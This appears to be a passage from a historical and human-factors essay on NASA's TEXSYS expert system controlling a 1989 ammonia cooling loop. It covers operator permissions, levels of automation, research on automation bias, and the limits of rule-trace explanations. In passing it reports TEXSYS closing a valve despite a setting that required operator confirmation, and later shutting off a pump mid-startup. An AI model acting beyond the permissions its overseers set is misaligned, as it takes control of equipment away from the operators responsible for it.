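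Hendler and Wilson, of the University of Maryland, proposed that the expert system should monitor the person. Their paper, in a collection edited by Rash (1989), *1989 Goddard Conference on Space Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, concerns a robot arm that a person and a planning program take turns controlling. Usually, the program is idle during the person's turn. When it regains control, it must either check everything again, which takes time, or assume that nothing important has changed, which may be false if, for example, the person has removed a bolt that the program had put in place.

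In a small simulation, a robot pushed blocks around a grid. A person and a program could both command the robot, and the program received each of the person's commands before the robot carried it out. The program kept separate lists of goals still to achieve, goals achieved and goals to achieve again. In one example, the program had already moved a block to its target when the person told the robot to move right, which would have pushed the block away. The program warned the person and asked for confirmation. If the person insisted, the robot made the move and the program added the goal to the list of those to achieve again. The program's knowledge did not include using one block to push another, so it sometimes asked the person to take over.

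The person therefore made the final decision, while the program still tracked the position of every block. A similar arrangement for the cooling loop would have sent the operator's commands straight to the controller, with TEXSYS monitoring and issuing warnings when necessary. This seems the better division of authority, because a TEXSYS crash would then stop the warnings without blocking the commands.

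However, the simulation was very simple, and Hendler and Wilson said what it left out. A person moves a real robot arm continuously instead of typing one command at a time, so it is much harder to recognize which goal a movement is about to undo. The warning must also arrive before the damage. TEXSYS had slow cycles, so its warnings about many of the operator's valve movements would have come too late.

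### The controls outside the expert system

At Johnson, the rule of "one commander at a time" applied only to commands sent through TEXSYS. The staff could also use the controller's own screens and a manual panel, neither of which depended on TEXSYS. The panel had switches for the isolation valves, the regulating valve and the pump's power, a kill circuit, and a relay that stopped the pump automatically if the bearing flow fell too low.

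The staff used these controls often. After the gas alarms on August 11, they switched off the valve panel to shut down the loop. Low bearing flow caused an automatic shutdown on August 14 and two more on August 28. When TEXSYS was off line or too slow, the staff used the controller to finish procedures.

The relay gave no protection during startup. The procedure was to override it before switching on the pump, presumably because the bearing flow starts at zero, and to arm it only after the valves were open and the flow was clearly above 0.24 gallons a minute. Somebody therefore had to watch the bearing flow while TEXSYS and the operator were most likely to send conflicting valve commands.

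The staff also needed rules among themselves. Before startup, they turned off control privileges on the controller's screens. They could activate control functions on an additional screen if the engineer in charge asked and the test director agreed. This simple arbitration procedure did not rely on the expert system.

The manual controls made TEXSYS's model less reliable, since each use could introduce a change that TEXSYS had not commanded. That drawback was worth accepting because the controls let operators stop the ammonia equipment when the experimental software failed.

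### Permission for each task

Besides sending commands, the operator could limit what TEXSYS did on its own. The operator could choose advisory or autonomous mode separately for each task, so that TEXSYS might change the setpoint freely but request approval before venting gas.

The project's glossary distinguishes two replies an operator could give. Acknowledging a message meant only that the operator had read it, and TEXSYS kept working while it waited. Confirming meant that the operator also gave permission for the proposed action. A request for confirmation blocked the system's activities until the operator answered, and the operator could veto the action. A warning about a faulty sensor might need only an acknowledgment, while a proposal to stop the pump would need confirmation.

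When the ammonia tests began in July 1989, TEXSYS needed confirmation for its tasks. The team gradually relaxed this requirement over 33 days of testing, until only venting gas and turning off the pump still needed permission. Glass gives no reason for these exceptions, but both are easy to defend, because venting released ammonia along with the unwanted gas and stopping the pump stopped the whole loop.

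Experience with venting supports the first exception. When the setpoint fell from 70 to 35 degrees Fahrenheit, TEXSYS requested venting more often than the operators thought necessary. They either vetoed the task or used a third reply, which marked it as successfully completed although no venting had taken place. That reply cleared the request but left the program with a false record.

The second exception may not have lasted. On September 1, TEXSYS turned off the pump in the middle of a startup because its computer had paused to clear memory and its model did not yet show that the pump was running. Glass does not say whether anyone had confirmed the action.

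The permission system also had faults. On July 26 TEXSYS closed a valve although the operator had set the task to require confirmation. The programmers then added a prompt to that task, which suggests that the setting had no effect unless the task contained a prompt. Two days later, TEXSYS reported that the operator had vetoed its monitoring of the pump. The operator denied this, and the log lists a network problem as the cause. On August 2 the operator could not veto several tasks that false alarms had started, because the programmers had tied them to one of the program's core processes.

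People also forgot how they had set the tasks. During the demonstration week, the emergency shutdown procedure still required confirmation because of a setting left over from an earlier session, and this delayed one shutdown by several minutes. Requiring confirmation protects the equipment from dangerous actions but adds to the danger when the equipment needs a quick response.

### Orders to the operator

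TEXSYS could not control the loop's electric heaters or the carts that supplied hot and cold fluid, so staff operated them by hand. When a procedure required less heat, TEXSYS instructed the operator to reduce it, then checked the readings repeatedly until the heat load had fallen. To find out whether the regulating valve had stuck open, it prompted the operator to raise the coolant temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit and checked whether the loop's temperature followed.

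In these procedures the program decided what physical work to do, and the person did it. TEXSYS also depended on the operator to switch off sensors that it had found to be faulty. On August 29 an operator had left a bad temperature sensor on, and TEXSYS used it to diagnose a nonexistent fault in the cooling supply.

Hack and Healey's 1987 plan, *TDAS*, had described TEXSYS as an "intelligent assistant" to the thermal engineers. In an account of the 1989 tests, Glass says that TEXSYS "in effect became the bus operator", under the supervision of the test manager, and compares its performance to a novice's. NASA had planned this kind of supervisory control, but the supervisor needed a lot of help. One member of staff looked after TEXSYS, corrected its record of what the loop was doing and forced stalled tasks to end. Glass recommends making the system usable without an experienced software expert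 in the room.

### Where TEXSYS fits on a scale of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, which engineers still use to compare how systems divide authority between people and computers. At the lowest level, the person does everything without the computer's help. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists several levels in between. The computer may suggest actions, carry out an action once the operator approves, or give the operator a limited time to refuse before it acts. It may also act first and tell the operator afterwards, or only on request.

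TEXSYS operated at several of these levels at once. It could only recommend actions for the heaters, and it needed approval before venting. By the end of testing, it did most other tasks itself and reported what it did.

If the operator does not answer, the computer does nothing under TEXSYS's blocking confirmation, whereas it goes ahead if the operator has only a limited time to refuse. Blocking suits an action such as venting, which the operator cannot undo and which can usually wait. A time limit would have suited the emergency shutdown better, because delay was the greater danger there. The team could choose whether TEXSYS asked for confirmation on each task, but Glass describes no setting with a time limit.

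Rating a system at a single level of automation also obscures the difference between reasoning and acting. TEXSYS collected data and diagnosed faults automatically even when it needed permission to act on them. Shneiderman (2020) explains in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

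Shneiderman also objects that a one-dimensional scale implies that more automation must mean less human control, while good design should aim for a high degree of both. The Johnson loop partly supports him, since TEXSYS could run most procedures alone and the staff could still stop the pump at the panel whenever they wanted. But TEXSYS lost track of the loop when people used controls it could not monitor. Combining high automation with high human control requires the automation to track what the person does, which is the problem Hendler and Wilson had tried to solve.

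The scale is still used despite the criticism. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to programs that help people explore data and found only five of the ten levels. At the highest of the five, the program acted by itself and then informed the person. The review recommends choosing a level to suit the task, the users and the circumstances, much as the TEXSYS team had done for each task.

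### A system for astronauts and scientists

Another team at Ames divided authority according to who was using the system. Castellano and colleagues, in a paper in Rash, describe the software for the Superfluid Helium On-Orbit Transfer project, an experiment in moving very cold liquid helium between two tanks in the space shuttle's cargo bay. A scientist on the ground would control most of the operations, and the ground software gave this specialist full, low-level control. NASA planned to have two identical ground computers, but only one could send commands at a time.

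The software on the shuttle included a rule-based expert system called AFDex, which was to run a helium transfer without help from the ground. AFDex would send the commands, monitor the readings, diagnose problems and plan a recovery, and the astronaut could choose between recovery strategies. Because the astronauts were not specialists in helium, the software would show them only the information and controls for the current phase. At the time of the paper, AFDex had 84 rules and ran on a laptop computer.

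One display covered the case where the equipment had not confirmed a command in time. The astronaut could wait longer, assume that the equipment had received the command, send it again, or put the experiment on standby and leave the program. The program thus prompted the astronaut to decide how to handle the uncertainty, whereas TEXSYS might have continued with a wrong model.

AFDex could keep reasoning while a question was on the screen and interrupt the question if something more urgent happened, whereas a confirmation in TEXSYS blocked activity until the operator replied. The AFDex design seems better for a crew with other duties, although a program that keeps reasoning must also check that the proposed action still makes sense when the answer comes.

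Three other programs on the shuttle monitored the experiment but could not send commands. If the crew lost contact with the ground for a long time, these programs could not complete the operations they were monitoring, so the team was considering adding rule-based control to them.

The table below compares these divisions of authority with CLEAR's. The TEXSYS entry comes from a daily log of tests on live hardware. The others come from design descriptions or a simulation, so they are weaker evidence of how well each division worked.

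| System | Task | What the program could do | What the person did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEXSYS | Run a cooling loop and handle its faults | Act alone on most tasks by the end of testing; ask before others | Confirmed or vetoed actions, changed heat loads, used manual controls | Hardware tests in 1989 |
| CLEAR | Diagnose faults in a satellite's communications link | Advise only | Decided and acted | Design before launch |
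| Morris and colleagues' G2 system | Monitor and control a cooling system and manage its faults | Monitor, control and diagnose | Could change valves through the interface, which also updated the model | System description |
| Hendler and Wilson's planner | Move blocks with a simulated robot | Act during its turn; warn during the person's turn | Could take over after any step and had the final word | Simple simulation |
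| AFDex | Transfer helium aboard the shuttle | Run the transfer and plan recoveries | Could choose the recovery strategy | Prototype before flight |

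## How did people perform when an expert system advised them?

Most of the systems described so far left the final decision to a person. This protects the equipment only if the person can tell good advice from bad, often quickly and after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. Before NASA began work on TEXSYS, some psychologists doubted that people could do this. Over the next fifteen years, they and their colleagues in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tested it.

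### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) raised doubts about automating process plants and aircraft. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them will automate whatever is predictable enough, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator then has to handle the least predictable situations without the routine work that would have helped prepare them.

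Someone who adjusts the valves on a cooling loop by hand every day, for example, learns how long the temperature takes to settle after a change and notices when it takes too long. An operator who only watches an expert system make the adjustments has less chance to learn this. If the expert system fails, that operator must find the fault and control the loop while still learning how it behaves.

Bainbridge had better evidence for some of her premises than for others.

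| Premise | What Bainbridge based it on |
|---|---|
| Operators lose manual skills that they do not use | Studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators; no study of the loss itself |
| People forget what they know about a plant if they rarely use it, and classroom teaching cannot replace practice | General principles of memory |
| An operator needs time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing | Her own earlier work, and operators' habit of arriving 15 to 30 minutes before taking over |
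| Nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour | Laboratory experiments on attention, going back to 1950 |
| A person cannot check, in real time, a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors | Reasoning alone |
| Designers' own errors cause many operating problems | Data that the people who collected them were reluctant to publish |

The limit on attention has the strongest support. Glass gave no measurements when he wrote that people are bad at waiting for rare anomalies, but Bainbridge could cite many experiments. Those experiments don't fully support her claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", because an operator in a control room has more to look at and do than a volunteer in an attention experiment.

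The evidence on manual skill is less direct. In the studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. She infers that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may come to perform like an inexperienced one. This is plausible, but proving it would require following the same operators over time.

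Her point about checking the computer doesn't depend on experimental evidence. If engineers install a computer because human judgment is too slow or too poor for a task, they cannot expect a person to verify each decision as it happens. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This applies most clearly to fast numerical controllers. It applies less clearly to TEXSYS, which took tens of seconds to reason, could explain its diagnoses, and was tested with engineers in the room who knew more about the loop than the program contained. A later crew that had learned the loop mainly by watching TEXSYS would have been less able to check it.

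Good automation can also hide a fault. If a controller opens a valve a little wider each hour to make up for a slow leak, the flow stays normal and the operator learns of the leak only when the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to fail obviously instead of gradually.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how fast the process was and how costly it was to stop. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, as the Johnson loop did when the flow to the pump's bearings fell too low. Where the process must keep running, operators could control it by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training would have to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.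 Bainbridge noted that it makes little sense to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a problem. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job.

She was also skeptical about computers that give advice, because a person following advice acts more slowly and less smoothly than one who has worked out the actions alone, and gets no practice in diagnosis. If the person merely carries out an instruction, the computer might as well operate the device directly. The TEXSYS engineers had a practical reason for having the program give instructions about the heaters, since it could not control them itself.

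The early experiments Bainbridge reviewed had mixed results. In one, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, manual control was better when there was only one variable to control, but an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the pilot had much more to do. A computer's help may therefore be worth the work of supervising it mainly when the person is busy, which is also when they have the least time to supervise it.

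### The technician as data gatherer

Many diagnostic expert systems of the 1980s worked like MYCIN, asking questions for a person to answer. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports observations of technicians using such a system to troubleshoot a piece of electromechanical equipment. The program chose the tests, and the technician was supposed to carry them out, enter the results and wait for the next request.

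The technicians had to do much more than follow the program's instructions and enter answers. Some instructions were too vague to follow without knowing their purpose. A technician could also make a measurement incorrectly or enter a wrong answer, and the program would then base its diagnosis on the error. Some faults were outside the program's knowledge. To recover, the technician had to understand the equipment and take an active part in the diagnosis, and the design gave little help with either.

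This study was observational, so it could not show how much better the same technicians would have done with a different program. It does show that the program's success depended on expertise its designers had treated as unnecessary. Similarly, in the TEXSYS tests two years later, a staff member had to correct the program's record of the loop and force stalled tasks to end.

### Recovering after the adviser fails

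Bainbridge had predicted that people who were monitoring an automatic system would be slow to take over from it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with an expert system that helped people choose routes in a navigation task. They varied how much of the decision the person kept, then made the expert system fail and measured how long people took to decide without it. They also measured situation awareness, which is how well a person knows what is happening and understands what it implies.

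People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive thinking, in which people who evaluate a computer's choice process the information less thoroughly than people who must make the choice. They observed the loss of awareness and the delay but had to infer the cause. The test was also too short to measure whether skills fade over months or years, which was a large part of Bainbridge's worry.

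The work can be shared so that the person stays involved, but it matters a good deal which part the person keeps. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation worked, the computer helped most by carrying out actions that had already been chosen. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

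The experiment therefore does not simply support the idea that more human involvement is better. By the end of testing, TEXSYS carried out most procedures itself. These results suggest that this is the most useful thing to automate in normal operation, but one of the riskier things to automate if the program might fail. However, the participants were doing an unfamiliar laboratory task, and engineers who had run the loop for months before TEXSYS arrived would probably have kept more of their ability to take over.

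### Thirty pilots and a recommended route

In these experiments the program stopped working, so people at least knew they had to work without it. An expert system can also keep running and give bad advice. Engineers call a program brittle when it performs well in the situations its designers anticipated but poorly in others, often without any sign that something has changed.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy studied brittle advice with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in flight should do about bad weather ahead. One screen showed a map of the current weather and the forecast for an hour later, and a second gave the arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four possible routes.

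The experimenters assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the program:

1. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and altitude.
2. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
3. In the automatic version, the computer offered a route as soon as the problem appeared. The pilot could accept it, ask for another or draw one.

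All the pilots could see the same weather information. Each session took about three hours, half of it training. Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms crossed the planned route. All 30 pilots chose to go north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots with the request version, and nine of the ten with the automatic version, took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

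The pilots' comments suggest why. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose each leg separately. To choose the leg that passed the storm, they zoomed in on that part of the map, saw how close the shorter path ran to the forecast thunderstorms, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the pilots who started from the computer's route looked at the whole route on the national map and thought it looked fine. The computer treated the forecast as certain, and these pilots tended not to question it.

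Both routes were reasonable, so the first case shows that advice changed what pilots thought about, but not that it did harm. The experimenters had predicted that automatic suggestions would make people think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this would affect the first case. They admitted that, as designers, they had looked at the computer's route much as the pilots had.

In the second case, the computer's advice was clearly useful. Pilots could go north or south of a storm. The thunderstorm cell to the south looked smaller than the one to the north, but the southern route ran into headwinds, used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, and three of those ten had not looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten who could request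 a route.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would give bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area between Wyoming and Texas. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, the computer proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms there change quickly, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer, and the computer would also propose one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

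One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who were shown one automatically. The table shows how many pilots in each group made the choice named in each case.

| Case and choice | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
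| 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: the northern route that the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The third case is useful in arguments about machine advice more often than the others, but its numbers are small. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for the split between one, three and four pilots. The chi-square test they used for the first two cases gives a probability of about 0.3 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because pilots with the automatic version had already seen two good suggestions and had some reason to trust the next one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing advice first from the effect of having found it reliable.

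The pilots' behavior in the third case is more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Several of the pilots who chose the bad route had first worked out a western route, but rejected it solely because it passed through moderate turbulence in its last third. They then chose the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. One of them said in the interview that he would have preferred a western route.

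Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because the pilots had not stopped working when the computer gave them an answer. They treated its suggestion as a default and demanded more of the alternatives. Instead of telling pilots to try harder, the usual remedy for overreliance, it might be better to have the computer present its best route in each direction, so that they have to compare the routes. Layton and colleagues proposed this but did not test it, and they conceded that people might fix on the choices offered and miss a better one.

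Pilots who had to sketch the whole route themselves also sometimes chose poorly. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route in the third case picked the best-looking next point each time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another sketching pilot flew around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route required. In the fourth case, an isolated storm near Dallas left few plausible routes, and which of the three versions a pilot used made little difference.

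The pilots made these decisions at a desk, using a program they had known for less than two hours. They had no crew, air traffic controller or dispatcher to question the plan. A second experiment, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the procedure with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. Considering both groups together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) found that a suggestion made early, while a person was still assessing the problem, could change how that person understood the situation and judged the alternatives. The person who approves the final decision, whom designers often treat as a safeguard against brittle software, is a weaker safeguard if the software has already shaped their view of the problem.

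### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call the habits that Bainbridge had described in operators complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automatic system less closely than its record warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice, or the absence of any, more weight than other evidence. The two overlap because someone who has stopped checking will not see the evidence that the machine is wrong.

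Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers simplified cockpit tasks on a computer. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

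The result suggests that complacency comes less from laziness than from how people divide their attention. People with several tasks focused on the ones they thought needed attention, and a system that behaved consistently seemed to need little. This is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when a rare failure matters much more than the routine tasks that compete with it. An operator running the Johnson loop's heaters by hand, reading procedures and answering prompts from TEXSYS was in a similar position, and the team asked for fewer confirmations as the tests went on.

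Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in the later 1990s, with professional pilots in a simulator and with students on simpler tasks. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automatic system did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows an automatic instruction although other instruments contradict it. The pilots made both kinds of error, and in one example they shut down an engine after a false fire warning that the other engine readings did not support. Some later remembered seeing readings that would have confirmed the fire, although the simulator had not shown any.

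The student experiments included a comparison group that had the same instruments but no automatic aid. When the aid failed to report an event or gave a wrong instruction, students who had it did worse than those who had only the instruments. This is stronger evidence of bias than the pilots' mistakes alone, because it rules out that the events were simply hard to notice. The pilot study suggests that the effect also occurs in trained professionals, but its size may differ because the students had much less training and much less to lose than an operator or a pilot.

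These findings also mean that operators can take the lack of a message as advice. An operator who saw no new messages on the TEXSYS screen might have had trouble telling whether the loop was healthy, the program was slow, or the readings had stayed inside a deadband that was too wide.

### Letting the person go first

If an early suggestion biases people, the program could wait until they have done some work. A critiquing system takes a person's partial or finished solution as input and comments on it, so the person cannot start from the machine's answer. The program can also point out that one step looks wrong without knowing how to solve the whole problem.

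Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) built such a system, described in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, for medical technologists who identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. A technologist compares the patient's reactions to a set of known blood cells and rules out antibodies one by one. Ruling out the wrong one can lead to a wrong diagnosis. AIDA let technologists mark these steps on the screen as they would on paper, checked the steps against its rules, and displayed a warning when one appeared to be wrong or missing.

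Technologists who used AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the experiment's four cases than a control group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). The experiment did not compare AIDA with a program that gives its answer first, so it does not show that criticism works better than that approach.

In 1999, Guerlain and colleagues from the same group published a later evaluation of critiquing, which is more useful for judging brittleness because one of the cases lay partly outside the program's knowledge. The critic helped most on the cases that the program could handle well. On the case it could not handle well, technologists with the critic still did no worse than those without it. This is encouraging, since the pilots in the flight-planning study had seemed to do worse when a problem went beyond the computer's knowledge. But this is one difficult case in one kind of laboratory work,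 and Philip Smith of Ohio State University took part in both lines of research, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Criticism also saves little time, because the person must do the work first, and it requires that work to be in a form the program can read. Antibody identification suits criticism because technologists already mark each step on a worksheet. An operator who looks at a rising temperature and reaches for a valve leaves no such record. Hendler and Wilson's planner, which warned about the person's commands, came closer to a critic for running equipment. A critic as slow as TEXSYS would have been most useful for decisions that could wait, such as whether to vent gas.

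### Do the effects still hold?

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) reassessed Bainbridge's argument and examined case studies from three fields in which people depend heavily on technology. It found that machines had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies remained. It also described a new irony, in which cheap cloud computing let developers bypass their companies' procedures and build less dependable systems as a result. These case studies can show that such problems still occur, but not how common they are.

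*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the stronger of the two, the combination tended to do worse when that was the AI and better when it was the person, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, the kind of work TEXSYS's operators and the pilots were doing.

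The programs in those experiments differed widely, and most did not use rules taken from specialists, so the average is not an estimate for expert systems, though it is consistent with the older results. Adding a person to a machine improves on the machine alone only if the person can recognize its mistakes, and Bainbridge gives reasons why that ability may be weakest where designers count on it.

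Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and found that people still rely too much on automated recommendations. The degree of over-reliance depends on their expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard the recommendation is to verify. Explanations do not reliably reduce it, and those that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. This is awkward for designers of expert systems, who claimed that the ability to explain a conclusion was one of the systems' main advantages over conventional software.

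## What was the advanced operator interface meant to do, and did it help?

Designers of advanced operator interfaces wanted to help operators decide whether to accept or reject an expert system's conclusion, which is hard to judge from the conclusion alone. They thought that an operator who could see the state of the equipment, the program's reasoning and its next step would notice when the program went wrong and be ready to take over.

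Each kind of information should help the operator catch a different mistake. If TEXSYS reports a blocked evaporator, the operator can check a diagram of the cooling loop to see whether the flow has fallen. A record of the reasoning can show that the program used a sensor the operator knows is unreliable. A list of pending actions gives the operator a chance to stop the program before it closes the wrong valve.

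This works only if the operator looks at the right display in time, understands it, and knows enough about the equipment to disagree with the program. Most experiments on these displays tested only whether operators understood them.

### HITEX's two screens

The TEXSYS project tried to provide all three kinds of information through its operator interface, HITEX. An early paper, *Hitexs* (Roske-Hofstrand and Remington, 1988), described it as a context-sensitive interface through which the person and the machine would diagnose faults together. By the 1989 tests, HITEX ran on its own Lisp machine, with a color screen for the cooling loop and a black-and-white one for the expert system.

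Glass lists twelve displays for the color screen, including a schematic of the whole loop, closer diagrams of the evaporators and condensers, a table of sensors, plots of current or stored readings, and a "status-at-a-glance" summary. The operator chose which displays to open and arranged them in windows. To open or close an isolation valve, the operator clicked on it in the main schematic and selected "Toggle Valve State" from a menu.

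A toggle command reverses the valve's current state, so the operator needs a correct display to know what the command will do. If a schematic shows a closed valve as open, an operator who tries to close it with the toggle will open it instead. The other screen avoided this problem by having separate commands for opening and closing valves.

The expert system's screen displayed warnings, diagnoses, the justification for each diagnosis, and a log. It also had a menu of thirteen procedures and the prompts TEXSYS used to request permission to act.

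The same screen displayed the program's current tasks as a tree. In an emergency shutdown, for example, the main task had three branches: close the valve that isolates the accumulator, switch off the pump, and remove the heat. The heat-removal branch split into requests for the operator to shut down the heating carts and turn down the electric heaters. The tree let operators see TEXSYS's goal and which part of the job it had reached.

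The color screen got its data through a link to the data system TDAS, while TEXSYS sent its own messages to the expert system's screen once per update cycle. When the TDAS link failed on July 27, 1989, the color screen went down but the expert system's screen kept working. Having separate feeds was useful, but it also meant that the screens could show the loop at different moments, particularly when TEXSYS was slow.

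The operator also had to check a diagnosis on one screen against readings on the other, which were visible only if the operator had opened the right plot. The team set up the plots in advance when it rehearsed its demonstration on August 17, but an operator facing an unexpected fault would have had to find them while reading the warnings.

### What a rule trace leaves out

A rule trace lists the rules a program used to reach a conclusion and the facts that satisfied them. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, made such traces a standard feature of expert systems. A physician could ask why MYCIN was requesting a piece of information and see the rule it was trying to apply, or ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. Programmers could provide these traces with little extra work because the program already contained the rules.

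HITEX's justifications were of this kind, and Glass himself calls them "complex rule traces". The name of one rule for excessive heat listed its conditions: surface temperature rising over the short term, vapor outlet temperature rising over the long term, and too much heat. The team had also made "provisions" for explaining procedures, which suggests this part was unfinished.

In 1983 William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, showed why a trace is often a poor explanation. One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. The specialist who supplied the rule knew this, but the program worked without it. A physician who read the trace could see which rule had applied, but not whether a dangerous infection would justify an exception.

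A false alarm on the cooling loop shows the same weakness. One condition in the rule for a blocked evaporator was a high ratio of the temperature difference between the evaporator's surface and the incoming ammonia to the heat load. If a coolant line is blocked, the surface gets hotter for the same amount of heat, so the ratio rises. On August 30, however, the operators reduced the heat while the loop was moving to a lower setpoint, and the cooler ammonia made the temperature difference larger. Both changes raised the ratio, and TEXSYS reported a blockage. If the difference went from 10 degrees at 2 kilowatts to 12 degrees at 1 kilowatt, for example, the ratio would go from 5 to 12 with nothing blocked. A trace would have correctly shown that the ratio was high and the rule had fired, but the operator needed to know that the rule was reliable only when the loop was steady.

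The pressure-sensor test gives a more complete example. It took place with the loop at about 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and Glass describes the main steps:

1. The engineers put a false one-volt signal on the channel for the ammonia pressure at the inlet of one evaporator. The reading fell to 50 pounds per square inch (psi).
2. TEXSYS entered the value in its model and compared it with nearby pressures, which were about 144 psi.
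3. It considered the possible causes of the mismatch in separate hypothetical "worlds".
4. It selected a faulty sensor as the cause because the other pressure readings agreed, and marked the sensor as abnormal.
5. This mark triggered a rule for pressure-sensor faults. The rule declared one fault in the sensor and another, more general fault in the instrumentation.
6. TEXSYS sent HITEX a message that the sensor was faulty, asked whether the operator wanted to turn it off, and warned that the fault might recur if the operator left it on.

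The fault rule fired in step 5, after TEXSYS had already made its diagnosis. A trace of that rule amounts to "the sensor is abnormal, therefore the sensor is faulty". An operator who doubted the diagnosis would want to examine steps 2 to 4, where TEXSYS compared the pressures and eliminated the other causes. A longer trace might include the comparisons, but the operator would still have to work out why they ruled out a real loss of pressure.

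The engineers' written procedure for the same fault comes much closer to a useful explanation. It called for checking that the reading was between 0 and 230 psi, that it was within 5 psi of a backup channel, and that the pressures at five points on the loop agreed to within 15 psi. The false reading of 50 psi was within range, so the first check alone would have missed the fault, but the reading failed the other two checks by a wide margin.

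With these checks and a little physics, HITEX could have displayed something like this:

> The inlet pressure reads 50 psi, but the backup channel and the other evaporators read about 144. If the pressure had really fallen to 50, the liquid ammonia would be boiling in the line, and the flow and temperature readings show no sign of that. The sensor has probably failed. Use the backup channel, and reconsider this diagnosis if a second pressure begins to fall.

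An operator can argue with this version because it gives the evidence, names the main alternative and why it was rejected, and identifies a reading that would change the conclusion. Most of the evidence was already available. A printout of the color screen from the test includes a diagram of the evaporator and plots of five pressures, so an operator who had opened those plots could have seen which pressure differed from the others without consulting the trace.

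Even a good explanation of TEXSYS's latest diagnosis would not show all of the program's assumptions. Its "abnormal" label could remain after the fault that caused it was gone. On August 31 the program missed a blockage because nobody had reset a valve's status after the previous test. The readings from the loop could not have revealed this error because it was in the program's stored data. An operator who is supposed to catch such errors needs a display of the program's current assumptions.

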